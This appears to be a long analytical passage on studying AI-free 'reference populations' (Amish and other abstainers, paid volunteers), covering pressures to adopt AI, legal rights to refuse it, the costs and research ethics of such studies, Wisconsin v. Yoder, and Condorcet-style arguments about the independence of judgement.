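Most members of a reference population would have to earn a living without AI for years. If colleagues or competitors do better with AI, abstainers will be tempted to use it too, whatever they think of it. Amish firms in Holmes County, for example, have started using chatbots for emails and contracts, although their church still forbids smartphones.

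### How imitation spreads AI use

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) builds on Henrich's model of lost skills in Tasmania. It assumes that AI lowers both α, the typical error in copying the most skilled person, and β, the variation in results. People then copy more accurately, but their results vary less, so fewer of them surpass the person they copied by chance.

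The size of these effects depends on how people use AI. Those who use it as a complement ask for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while those who use it as a substitute let it produce most of the result. In the paper's first comparison, complement use cuts the error by 20 percent and the variation by 5 percent, while substitute use cuts both by 50 percent. In each round, each agent also meets another at random and may adopt that agent's way of using AI, which is more likely the more skilled the other agent is.

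With the paper's starting values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the results are:

| | Average result, compared with the person copied | Gain per generation if all 1,000 people do the same |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | −0.71 | 2.74 |
| AI as complement | −0.53 | 2.76 |
| AI as substitute | −0.36 | 1.37 |

In a single mixed population, everyone copies the same top performer, so the average result, 0.577β − α, determines who gets ahead. Non-users do worse than both kinds of AI user. When an average non-user meets an average substitute user, the non-user has a 97 percent probability of switching. Substitute use eventually displaces complement use as well.

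Henrich's formula, −α + β(0.577 + ln N), gives the gain per generation. Substitute use does worst on this measure because it leaves fewer outstanding results for the next generation to copy. Zhong and colleagues also simulated two separate populations, one starting with 10 percent complement users and the other with 10 percent substitute users. The substitute population led at first, but the complement population overtook it after 18 generations. If a generation is a cohort of trainees that lasts five years, that would take 90 years, which is longer than any employer would wait.

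Boundaries between groups can change the outcome. Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 agents into three groups: one without AI, one with some complement users and one with some substitute users. When agents chose whom to imitate, they looked within their own group with a probability of 0.85 and otherwise in the whole population. Complement use slowly spread through all three groups, whereas without boundaries substitute use took over. In another set of runs, with different settings, complement use spread only when the in-group probability was above 0.9. (As printed, the settings for the 0.85 run give both kinds of use the same cut in error. That would leave substitute users no advantage, so one figure is probably a misprint.)

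In these results, boundaries preserve light use of AI but not abstention. The group that began without AI adopted it too, which can happen even when abstaining would be better for the group. Henrich's formula implies that any population that can improve without AI will improve faster without it if AI cuts variation by a larger percentage than error. The runs with the 0.9 threshold meet this condition because complement use cut error by 20 percent and variation by 50 percent. Complement use still spread because each new user gains immediately, while the whole group bears the loss later. In the model, a group continues to abstain only if it is completely isolated and has no AI users to copy.

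The model concerns skill, not values, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks strong empirical validation. It also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up learning enough to make up for the lost variety. But people in a reference population would probably copy the working methods of those who do better, as people in the model do. If a method involves talking to a chatbot, copying it also exposes their values to the chatbot's influence.

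### What employers require

Employers can pressure workers directly to adopt AI. Remote, a company of roughly 2,000 people that sells personnel software, gave its staff five paid hours for an AI course and told them that anyone who skipped it would fall short in their performance review. Its chief executive told Royle (2026), in *$3 billion Remote CEO told every employee to take a five-hour AI course*, that everyone took it. IgniteTech, a software company, replaced 80 percent of its staff after workers resisted AI, according to International Business Times UK's *Tech CEO Replaced 80% of Staff After Workers Refused to Embrace AI* (2026).

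Some employers set quotas for time on AI platforms or for tokens, the fragments of text AI companies use to measure usage. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article in which the Stanford researcher Arvind Karunakaran warns that people can use many tokens without creating much value. His research suggests that employees under such rules feel devalued and find ways to comply mindlessly. Company logs may therefore be an unreliable measure of AI's influence. The pressure may ease in places. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reports that incentives are changing as companies notice the cost.

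Most American workers can still avoid using AI regularly. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2026 survey of 20,275 workers in which 55 percent used AI for work less than once a month or not at all. But Gallup's polls show that the share who use it at least a few times a year rose from 21 percent in 2023 to 52 percent in the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter, 47 percent of employees said their organisation had integrated AI tools, up from 41 percent the quarter before, according to Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

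Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend on the question asked. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the past two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share rising from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports an average of about 41 percent over the latest six surveys for businesses with at least 250 employees. If the overall share kept rising by 8 points a year, it would pass half around the end of 2029. At that rate, a ten-year study that began now would run mostly in an economy where most businesses use AI.

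Pressure also seems to grow as coworkers adopt AI. In a survey by Lazer and colleagues, 66 percent of workers at workplaces where almost everyone used AI said their employer had come to expect more work from them, compared with 25 percent where only a few people used it.

### What refusing costs so far

Refusing AI still seems to put most businesses at only a small disadvantage. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Many small workshops could survive a disadvantage of that size.

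Refusing AI is a much greater disadvantage in some jobs. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 9 percent of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of the hours saved. Three in four workers in information and technology saved at least an hour, compared with one in five in hospitality. Someone who uses AI to finish 40 hours of work in 32 produces 25 percent more per hour. If labour is the only cost, a self-employed competitor who refuses AI would have to charge 25 percent more for each job to earn as much per hour. If AI saves just one hour a week, the difference is 2.6 percent.

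These savings are self-reported and may be overstated. The developers in METR's first study believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. There appears to be little published evidence on whether businesses that refuse AI charge more.

Refusing AI may also affect job security. James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* reports that 62 percent of laid-off workers had used AI once a year or less, compared with 50 percent of employed workers. The odds of having been laid off were thus about 1.6 times as high for people who used AI this rarely. The pattern remained after Gallup accounted for age, education, industry and time since the layoff. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026) reports that, in technology jobs, the estimated probability of being laid off was about 18 percent for people who used AI less than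 monthly and 6 percent for the rest.

These findings don't show that people lost their jobs because they refused AI. Only 1 percent of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, notes that AI users were already more likely to hold good jobs, and such jobs may be safer. The figure for technology workers is also based on a small group, fewer than 90 people if 13 percent of the survey's 660 laid-off respondents came from technology.

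### Rights to refuse AI or reach a person

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which protects religious beliefs and comparable non-religious ones, gives some American employees grounds to refuse to use AI at work. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *As bosses push workers to use AI* that the University of Kentucky exempted David Durman, an administrator, in September 2026 after he applied under the law. Durman is a Humanist and believes that handing decisions to AI weakens his moral responsibility. Erin Maus, a software engineer and Unitarian Universalist, had won a similar exemption in May.

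Both employers agreed to the requests, so neither case sets a legal precedent (Nugent, 2026, *The right to not use AI at work*). An employer can refuse an exemption that would impose substantial costs on the business, so this protection may weaken as employers can show greater savings from AI. Title VII also doesn't cover political or economic objections, let alone a wish to take part in research. A reference population that relied on Title VII would consist largely of people with strong convictions.

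Workers who are exempt from using AI still encounter it. Durman's colleagues, for example, can still send him emails that a chatbot wrote. *AI Refusal* (Lynch and Dekeyser, 2026) argues that refusal is always partial for this reason, and that workers' dependence on their wages limits it further.

People who refuse AI need services as well as jobs, and if a bank or clinic can be reached only through an AI system, they must use it or go without. There appears to be no published count of such services. Competition sometimes leads companies to bring back human staff. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, but a year later it was recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human.

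Some governments have given people legal rights to deal with a human or live offline. A Spanish law of December 2025 entitles customers of large companies and essential services to speak to a person on request. In 2023, 94 percent of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to a life offline. The European Union's data protection law lets people contest some important decisions that a computer makes alone, such as the refusal of a loan, and ask for a human to intervene. These rights make avoiding AI more practical, but the person who answers the phone may be reading out an AI's suggestions. A reference population would need a stronger right, to services in which nobody consults AI, which would be expensive to provide and hard to check.

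### Labels, subsidies and protected time

Customers might pay enough extra for human-made work to support the people who make it. In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. It permits minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling, and relies largely on the author's word. If AI gives competitors a 25 percent advantage, customers would have to pay a premium of about that size. Some may do so for a novel, but probably few would for an invoice or a tax return. The mark also covers only the book, so a certified novelist could still ask a chatbot for personal advice.

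Governments could instead give abstaining communities money or tax exemptions. Self-employed Amish people have been able to opt out of Social Security taxes since 1965, because their communities look after their own elderly. They give up the benefits in return, and the exemption covers only religious groups that have existed since 1950. A cutoff date like this stops people from founding a sect to avoid tax, but it would also exclude a new secular town that wanted to do without AI.

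Subsidies last only as long as their political support. Israel has long paid stipends to Haredi men who study religious texts full time, but in 2024 its High Court halted funding for students who were liable for military service. A reference population that depended on public money could also lose its funding and collapse halfway through a study.

Giving up AI for set periods is less of a disadvantage than refusing it entirely. Observant Jews put their devices away for about 25 hours every Sabbath, and it helps that their families and neighbours do the same. An employer could set aside one AI-free day a week. Someone who saves eight hours over a five-day week by using AI would then lose about an hour and a half of that saving. This might preserve skills and provide some judgements made without AI's help, but people would still bring whatever values they had absorbed from AI on the other days.

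### What 1,000 paid abstainers would cost

The most direct support is to pay people to go without AI, as Zhao and colleagues did for two weeks. A rough estimate for 1,000 people over ten years needs several assumptions:

- Each abstainer receives $40 a week, as in that trial, or $2,080 a year.
- In the more expensive version, abstainers also lose 10 percent of a $60,000 salary, and the study replaces the $6,000.
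- Checks and surveys cost $1,000 a year for each abstainer.
- Surveys of 1,000 AI users for comparison cost $200 a year each.
- Prices stay at today's level.

| | $40 a week only | $40 a week plus lost earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to abstainers | $20.8 million | $80.8 million |
| Checks and surveys of abstainers | $10 million | $10 million |
| Surveys of AI users | $2 million | $2 million |
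| Total | $32.8 million | $92.8 million |
| Total if 10 percent leave each year | $61 million | $173 million |

The last row assumes that 1,000 people must remain in each group at the end. Because some would leave, the study would have to start with about 2,870 in each. Replacing people who leave during the study would be cheaper, but the replacements would already have used AI for years.

With 1,000 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 2.5 points on an index with a standard deviation of 20. Detecting the 6-point effect in the ageing-parents example would take only 175 people per group and cost between $6 million and $16 million, before allowing for dropout. These figures assume that abstainers are scattered individuals, who would still live among AI users. Paying whole villages to abstain would insulate them better, but the study would then need many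 more people because neighbours' values tend to change together.

Payment could also change the values under study. In both versions an abstainer ends up $2,080 a year better off. That money might help a family take in a grandparent, and the family might then come to approve of doing so. To rule this out, researchers could pay the AI users $2,080 a year with no conditions, which would add $20.8 million to the cost of either version.

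### Who accepts the money

A fixed payment attracts the people who find it easiest to give up AI. For $40 a week, a hotel cleaner might agree to do so, but a programmer almost certainly would not. Suppose a third of the population would abstain for $40 a week, another third for $150 and the rest for $500, and that AI has moved their scores on the ageing-parents index by 2, 6 and 10 points respectively. The average effect across the population is 6 points, but a study that paid $40 would find an effect of 2 and one that paid $150 would find 4. Only a study that paid $500 would find 6, and paying 1,000 people that much each week for ten years would cost $260 million.

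Paying each person the least they would accept would cost about $120 million, but people would have a reason to overstate that amount. The first Facebook study faced a similar problem on a smaller scale. The researchers asked participants how much they would need to be paid to leave the site for four weeks, and the experiment included only the 61 percent who named less than $102. The results therefore provide little evidence about the people who valued Facebook most.

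Payment can also deter people who would have abstained from AI without it. In 1997 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee reported on a survey of Swiss residents near a proposed nuclear waste site. About half were willing to accept the site, but only a quarter were willing once the researchers mentioned compensation. An Amish district might react similarly if a university offered to pay for something its members regard as a religious duty. Researchers could instead make abstaining easier for such a community, for example by staffing a telephone line for official forms, and reserve cash for people who have no other reason to avoid AI. Large payments might also put undue pressure on poorer participants, but that is a separate, ethical question.

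## Ethics of keeping people without AI for comparison

Researchers can study people who already abstain from AI, pay volunteers to abstain, or study people who lack AI because a government, a company or a parent has withheld it. People in the third group did not choose to go without AI. They include most young children of the abstainers in the first two groups.

In the United States, research ethics largely follows the Belmont Report of 1979, under which researchers should respect people's choices, weigh harms against benefits and share the burdens of research fairly. Participants must understand what they are agreeing to and be free to leave. When researchers assign people to groups, many ethicists also require equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which group will be better off.

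### People who already abstain

Answering a questionnaire takes an hour of an Amish farmer's time and doesn't require the farmer to avoid AI, so ordinary consent is usually enough. A bishop can allow researchers into a district but can't consent on the farmer's behalf, and researchers shouldn't tell the bishop who took part. Districts are small, so if a report revealed that two households in one secretly used chatbots, neighbours might guess which ones, and the church could discipline them. Publishing only figures that combine many districts would be safer.

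Members can leave the study much more easily than they can leave their church. Researchers did not create that barrier, but a long study gives them a reason to want it to remain, because each member who leaves or buys a smartphone weakens the comparison. They should therefore never reward a community for keeping its members or its rules.

Equipoise isn't an issue at first, because nobody has assigned the abstaining communities to go without AI. The Tuskegee study shows how it can become one. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, while telling them it was treating them for "bad blood". After penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, officials kept it from the men and continued observing them until 1972. Likewise, researchers who learn that an AI tool would help an abstaining community have to tell its members, even if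 the community then adopts the tool and the study loses its reference population.

### Paying volunteers to abstain

Volunteers cannot easily give informed consent to ten years without AI, because nobody in 2026 can explain what they will be missing in 2033. Researchers could ask for consent again every year and describe what AI users have gained since.

Volunteers also need to be able to leave without a penalty. Bonuses for finishing reduce dropout by making it expensive to quit. If a study held back half of a $40 weekly payment until the end of the tenth year, someone who left after nine years would forfeit more than $9,000. It would be fairer to pay the full amount each week and accept more dropout. Volunteers who return to jobs that use AI may be behind their colleagues, so the study should pay for their training.

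The burden of living without AI is likely to fall on people who need the payment for taking part, while everyone who uses AI could benefit from the findings. Higher payments would attract people with better-paid jobs, but would also make the offer harder for a poor family to refuse. Researchers could spread the burden more evenly by inviting people at random and capping the share of participants from each income group.

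### Equipoise

Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argues that doctors may run a trial even if they firmly prefer one treatment, provided that informed experts disagree about which is better. He calls this disagreement "clinical equipoise". If doctors had to recommend whichever treatment they thought was better, most trials would be ruled out, since doctors usually have a hunch. Freedman doesn't require "theoretical equipoise", a perfect balance of evidence, because the first pair of patients could upset it. A trial must also be capable of settling the disagreement, and it should stop once the results are so strong that no open-minded expert who knew them would still favour the losing treatment.

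Freedman denies that consent can make up for a lack of equipoise. He thinks it is wrong for doctors to offer a treatment they know is inferior, even to patients who would accept it. He rejects the statistician Paul Meier's suggestion that most people would give up a modest expected benefit to help science. Meier's view is more persuasive for a holdout population, because giving up a chatbot is much less serious than giving up the best cancer drug, and the researcher is not the volunteer's doctor.

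Some ethicists would drop the equipoise requirement altogether. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argue that it wrongly applies a doctor's duties to research, as described in *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* (Binik, Weijer and colleagues, 2011). Binik and colleagues defend the requirement and extend it to trials that randomise whole schools or communities, where there may be no doctor. They base it on the trust between a state and the people it allows researchers to study.

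Equipoise probably still holds for everyday chatbot use by adults, because experts could reasonably disagree about whether a year without chatbots would leave someone better or worse off. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people became less lonely when they gave up AI, but some workers report that AI saves them a day a week.

Clinical equipoise also requires that a trial be able to settle a question. London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023), in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, note that this requirement gets less attention than the one about inferior treatment. If researchers ran a holdout study with 30 people per group when it needed 175, they would be asking people to give up AI for years and would probably learn nothing.

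### When AI clearly helps

Equipoise is harder to claim for some medical uses of AI. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists without AI, which is the standard method. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, with no increase in false alarms. Together with the number of cancers missed, these figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

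The rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, but this difference could easily arise by chance. The trial has also not shown that AI prevents deaths, and some of the extra cancers it found might never have become dangerous, so an expert could still want better evidence. But Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started using the method, which cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. It would be very hard to justify having 1,000 women give it up for a study of moral values, because screening might then miss one or two of their cancers each round.

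Such a study could allow AI-supported screening, because nothing in the process could influence a woman's view of what adult children owe their parents. The software analyses the images after the examination, and she notices no difference.

The same is true of software that alerts hospital staff when a patient is getting worse. Europa Press' *Una IA reduce un 18% la mortalidad de los pacientes hospitalizados* (2026) reports an 18 percent reduction in deaths with an American system. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes only an association between automatic alerts and fewer deaths. Even so, few volunteers would want to give up such alerts, and researchers studying values have no reason to ask them to.

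Language models that advise clinicians are a less clear case. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had a model's help and 2.0 percent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experts can therefore still disagree about the value of such help. Patients never saw the tool, according to the medical information service epocrates, but clinicians could pass on its advice in their own words. This would hardly affect a community's values when the advice is about a sore throat, but it could if a family asks whether a grandmother should move into a care home.

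A holdout study could therefore allow AI that reads scans, monitors patients or checks prescriptions, and exclude conversational AI. The Gur dynasty's ban draws a similar line. Researchers would need to allow exceptions for emergencies and record each use. They would also have to describe the result as the effect of conversational AI, not of AI in general. For example, if AI-read scans kept more grandmothers alive and families changed their views about housing them, the change would occur in both groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal it.

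### Withholding AI from people who did not choose it

Suppose a government blocked chatbots in 40 randomly chosen towns for five years. This would provide many communities to compare and avoid self-selection, but the residents would not have agreed to it and could escape only by moving. A vote wouldn't fully solve this. If 7,000 of a town's 10,000 adults voted to take part, the other 3,000 would lose access without having agreed.

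Binik and colleagues argue that a control group that receives only "usual care" isn't disadvantaged as long as experts disagree about the alternative. But in a town where most people already use chatbots, usual care includes chatbots, and blocking them takes something away. Delaying a service that hasn't arrived yet is easier to defend. If a state could afford AI tutors for only half of its schools this year, it could choose them by lottery. Pupils in the other schools would lose nothing they would otherwise have had, and researchers could compare the two groups until the rest got their tutors.

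### Children and *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

Children would be especially valuable to researchers because many have never used AI, while most adult volunteers have. They are also the least able to consent. American rules for federally funded research require a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, usually the child's agreement. With few exceptions, a study that offers healthy children no direct benefit may expose them only to minimal risk, roughly the risks of everyday life. A month without chatbots would surely count as minimal risk, but nobody knows whether a childhood without them would, since it might protect a child from harm or leave the child unprepared for work.

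The leading American case on parents who shield their children from outside influence is the Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three fathers, two of them Old Order Amish and one from a related church, took their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade. A county court convicted the fathers and fined them $5 each.

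The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's protection of religious freedom prevented the state from forcing these parents to send their children to high school. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that education is one of a state's most important functions. But he reasoned that one or two more years of school would add little to the training Amish children received at home, while high school threatened the survival of their religious community. He called the state's fear that children who left the Amish would be unprepared for life "highly speculative".

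Burger also came close to the idea of a refuge for values. He recalled that isolated religious orders had preserved important values of Western civilisation in the Middle Ages, and wrote that nobody could assume today's majority is right. But this was a supporting remark, and the parents won because of their religious rights, not because their way of life might be useful to others.

The ruling is narrow. Burger wrote that a purely secular way of life, such as Henry David Thoreau's withdrawal to Walden Pond for philosophical reasons, would not qualify, so parents in a secular town without AI could not rely on this case. Justice Byron White, who agreed with the result but found the question close, said the case would have been very different if the Amish had refused all schooling. Amish children had eight years to learn to read, write and do arithmetic. If using AI became as basic a skill as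 reading, keeping it from children until adulthood would look more like refusing them all schooling.

Justice William O. Douglas partly dissented because the Court had considered only the interests of the parents and the state. One daughter, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she left school because of her own religious beliefs, so Douglas agreed with the ruling for her father. Nobody had asked the children of the other two fathers for their views, and he wanted the lower courts to hear them first. He wrote that a child who wanted to become a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with Amish tradition, and without high school might be "forever barred from entry into the new and amazing world of diversity". The majority replied that the children were not parties to the case, and left open what should happen if a child wanted to go to school and the parents objected.

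For research, Douglas has the better argument. Researchers can ask every child, even if a court may have to limit itself to the parties before it. Douglas noted that the state had only 256 school-age Amish children in 1968, and cited psychologists who thought the moral and intellectual maturity of a 14-year-old approaches that of an adult.

How much preparation children need also depends on how many leave. Out of 100 children raised among the strict Andy Weaver Amish, only about 3 would have to manage outside the community, compared with 35 to 50 in the New Order.

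### When AI keeps outside ideas away

An essay about Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000 describes a much more complete form of insulation. It assumes that AI does not seize power, that people share the wealth it creates, and that no authority decides how much AI users must hear from outside their community. Parents could then ask an AI for thousands of enjoyable novels that fit their beliefs, a superb calculus tutor that never mentions evolution, and a monitor that reads every message their children receive.

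These parents would also have better reasons to worry, because AI could make media more addictive and make it easy to manipulate anybody. If nobody had to work, growing up in isolation would no longer hurt a child's career. And if people stopped dying of old age, the same church elders could remain in charge for a thousand years.

Optimists expect people to revise such beliefs once they have time to reflect. The essay argues that most people care more about beliefs central to their identity than about any principle for forming beliefs, and that they would switch to a different AI if one told them their faith was mistaken.

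One reader replied that the AI companies' own rules for their models would prevent this, but another thought OpenAI's published rules would let a community's leaders set up this kind of tutor. A more serious objection was that no company would sell a chatbot that stopped people from ever talking to an honest one, so nearly everyone would eventually meet an AI that cared about their welfare and could persuade them to leave a bad situation. The author answered that parents would reasonably want an AI to watch over their children's conversations with other chatbots, because some chatbots would try to exploit them. A law against this would require somebody to decide how everyone should reflect, and the United States already allows homeschooling.

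The perfect shield is the least certain part of this forecast. The reporters' test at the Haredi computer centre showed that today's filters are far from perfect. But the argument about parents is hard to dismiss, since an honest outsider and a manipulative one can look much the same to them. It also exposes a weakness in Douglas's solution, because asking a 14-year-old for an opinion means little if an AI has chosen everything the child has ever read.

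AI may itself make it possible to insulate a reference population from AI. For example, an AI filter could remove AI-written articles from a community's newspapers. But the community would then read only what the filter had let through, and this selection could influence its members too.

A shield like the homeschoolers' would also ruin the comparison, because it would stop values from changing at all. In the ageing-parents example, events raised the reference population's score from 50 to 54. If a shield had kept it at 50, researchers would estimate AI's effect as 10 points instead of 6. A filter would be more acceptable if it blocked text only for being written by an AI, regardless of the opinions in it, and if members could inspect the blocked text and turn the filter off.

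### Isolated Indigenous peoples

Some governments already keep outsiders away from whole peoples. Since 1987, Brazil has generally avoided contact with isolated groups in the Amazon. India bans travel within five nautical miles of North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have driven visitors away with arrows.

These policies exist partly because contact can be deadly. About half of the Nahua people in Peru died, mostly from respiratory diseases, after loggers made contact with them in 1984. The policies also respect choice, since many isolated groups know that outsiders exist and avoid them.

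Neither reason depends on what others might learn from these groups, so officials can respond when a group changes its mind. In 2014 members of an isolated group approached a village in the Brazilian state of Acre, and the government sent medical staff, who treated them for influenza. An official who valued the group as an untouched sample would have had a reason to discourage the contact.

The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill criticized these policies in 2015, arguing that small isolated groups are unlikely to survive in the long run and that governments should plan careful contact with medical care. Their argument, too, is about the groups' own welfare. Isolated peoples could not serve as a reference population, because asking for their consent would end their isolation and could kill them. But a community that abstains from AI could have similar protection, though only for as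 long as its members wanted it.

### Whether a reference population uses people as instruments

Immanuel Kant held that we should never treat people merely as a means, but always also as ends in themselves. A reference population seems to violate this principle, because its purpose is to help other people judge their own values. Its members may give up better jobs and easier lives so that AI users can find out how much their own values have changed.

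Even if AI companies have already enrolled everyone else in an experiment without asking, as some would argue, that doesn't justify a second experiment.

The best reply to the objection that comparison uses people as a means is that this is wrong only if they are used merely as a means. A blood donor is a means to a stranger's recovery but isn't wronged, because the donor knows what the blood is for, agrees to give it and can stop. Communities that abstain from AI also have their own reasons for living as they do, and would go on doing so if no researcher ever visited.

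When researchers' interests conflict with those of the people they study, their response shows whether they treat those people as more than instruments. If an Amish district votes to allow chatbots, researchers could thank its members and look for another district, or they could offer money to reverse the vote. Only the first response respects the members' right to decide. Respecting that right answers the concern about using people as instruments when they are adults who have agreed to take part, but not when they are children whose parents keep AI away to avoid losing a payment, or residents of a town that a government picks at random.

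### When each case could be defended

Studies of people who already abstain from AI are the easiest to defend. Each adult has to consent individually, apart from the community's leaders, and researchers have to keep members' secrets and tell them about any newly discovered benefits of AI. The community should also see the results before anyone else and be free to change its rules without losing anything it was promised.

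A study can pay volunteers to abstain from AI as long as experts disagree about whether the uses it forbids would make people better off. It has to be large enough for researchers to learn something from it, and it should allow medical and emergency uses of AI. An independent committee should review the evidence each year and be able to end the study, as in drug trials.

Withholding AI from adults without their consent is defensible only as a short delay, when there isn't enough of a service for everyone and a lottery decides who gets it first. The delay needs a fixed end date, and should end sooner if the service clearly benefits people.

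Researchers can study children whose parents already limit their use of AI, but they shouldn't pay parents to keep AI away from their children for years. From about the age of 14, a child should be able to refuse in private to take part, without the parents learning why. Teenagers should also learn to use AI before they have to earn a living, and researchers who want a record of their values without AI should survey them before they learn.

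## How much authority a small abstaining minority should have

Governments and AI companies could publish the results from a reference population without giving its members any power. At the other extreme, they could let a few thousand people who live without AI block a new system or help to train it. Giving the group more power requires a stronger justification and gives others a stronger motive to manipulate it.

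### Five degrees of authority

Publishing the results takes no power from anyone, so the public's interest in knowing how AI affects people is enough to justify it. The main risk is selective reporting. If researchers compare 20 unrelated values and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm on each, they have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one gap by luck. A campaign group could then publicise only that gap, or an AI company could publicise only the values that showed none. To prevent this, researchers should announce their questions in advance and publish every result.

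A stronger rule would require a public body to investigate whenever the gap passed a set size, and to explain itself if it then did nothing. British courts have a comparable power under the Human Rights Act 1998. They can declare a statute incompatible with human rights, but it stays in force until someone with the authority to change it does so. A trigger for public review makes sense if officials would otherwise ignore unwelcome results, but it also gives people a reason to answer dishonestly. In a reference population of 1,000, 100 members could move the average by 2 points if each shifted an answer by 20 points.

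Belgium's constitution offers a model for letting a minority delay a decision. If three quarters of the members of parliament from one language group declare that a bill would seriously damage relations between the communities, parliament suspends it and the government has 30 days to respond. A group can do this only once per bill, so it can't turn a delay into a veto. For AI, a delay would be easiest to justify before a step that is hard to reverse, such as closing the last offices where people can claim a pension without a chatbot. It would do less good before the release of a new model, because researchers need years to detect a change in people's values. Companies could abuse delays by funding complaints about a rival's product, and people who needed the product would have to wait.

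A veto would let 501 members of a group of 1,000 overrule a country of 260 million adults. Such a veto is defensible, if at all, only over decisions that would end the group's way of life, such as a law requiring chatbots in its schools. Without that limit, the group's leaders could sell their consent. People also tend to use vetoes for purposes they weren't meant for. In Northern Ireland, 30 assembly members could demand that a measure win support from both unionists and nationalists, a rule meant to protect each community from the other. In 2015 the Democratic Unionist Party used it to block same-sex marriage, which a narrow majority of the assembly had supported.

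Developers could also give abstainers a say in training by asking them to rate a model's answers. Abstainers live among AI users, so they have some claim to influence these systems, and earlier chatbots will have shaped their ratings less than users' ratings. But if a developer trained its assistant toward abstainers' views and its users adopted them, agreement between the two groups would no longer show that either was right. Training toward a fixed set of values also risks locking those values in. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform what a person cares about, and they warn that anchoring people to their current values may prevent such experiences. A developer could abuse the arrangement by advertising a few abstainers' ratings as proof of its independence.

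More power would also make the group a worse reference. Lobbyists have little reason to approach people whose answers only appear in a table. If the group's members could delay a product worth billions of dollars, every AI company would try to reach them, probably with AI-written letters.

### Five independent judges and a million followers

The argument for listening to a small group at all depends on its independence. The Marquis de Condorcet made this precise in a theorem he published in 1785. Suppose each person answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. Among five people, the chance that exactly three are right is 34.6 percent, that exactly four are right 25.9 percent, and that all five are right 7.8 percent. The majority is therefore right about 68 percent of the time, and this figure approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

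A million people who all follow one source are right only as often as the source, and the same can be true if they follow it only occasionally. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, analyses a model in which each person copies an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise judges alone. When the leader is wrong, a person who is right 60 percent of the time alone votes correctly with probability 0.6 × (1 − π). A large crowd can outvote the leader's mistake only if this exceeds one half, so π has to be below 1/6. If the source is also right 60 percent of the time, the results are:

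| Group | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Five independent people | 68% |
| 101 independent people | 98% |
| A million who copy the source one time in ten | Almost 100% |
| A million who copy it one time in five | 60% |
| A million who always copy it | 60% |

The theorem doesn't favour small groups as such. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a version with more realistic premises, in which large groups make mistakes but still do better than small ones. If AI users copied their chatbots' moral views one time in ten, they would collectively be much better judges than five abstainers. There appears to be no published estimate of how often users copy these views. The result also depends on how accurate the source is. If it were right 80 percent of the time, its million followers would be too, and it would take 17 independent people to match them.

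Consulting several chatbots may not restore independence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers that are each right 70 percent of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong together on about one in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2, this happens on about one in 2,000 questions, and with 0.5, on about one in 66. So a small group's disagreement with a unanimous set of chatbots could still be worth investigating.

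### Where the theorem stops helping

Abstainers may be independent of AI, but they aren't independent of one another. Members of an Amish district hear the same sermons and talk to the same neighbours. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a formula for the error that remains however large a group becomes, and it implies that the majority is right with probability

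Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

Here p is each member's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the leanings behind their votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, the majority vote of even an infinitely large community is right only 64 percent of the time, less often than the majority vote of five independent people.

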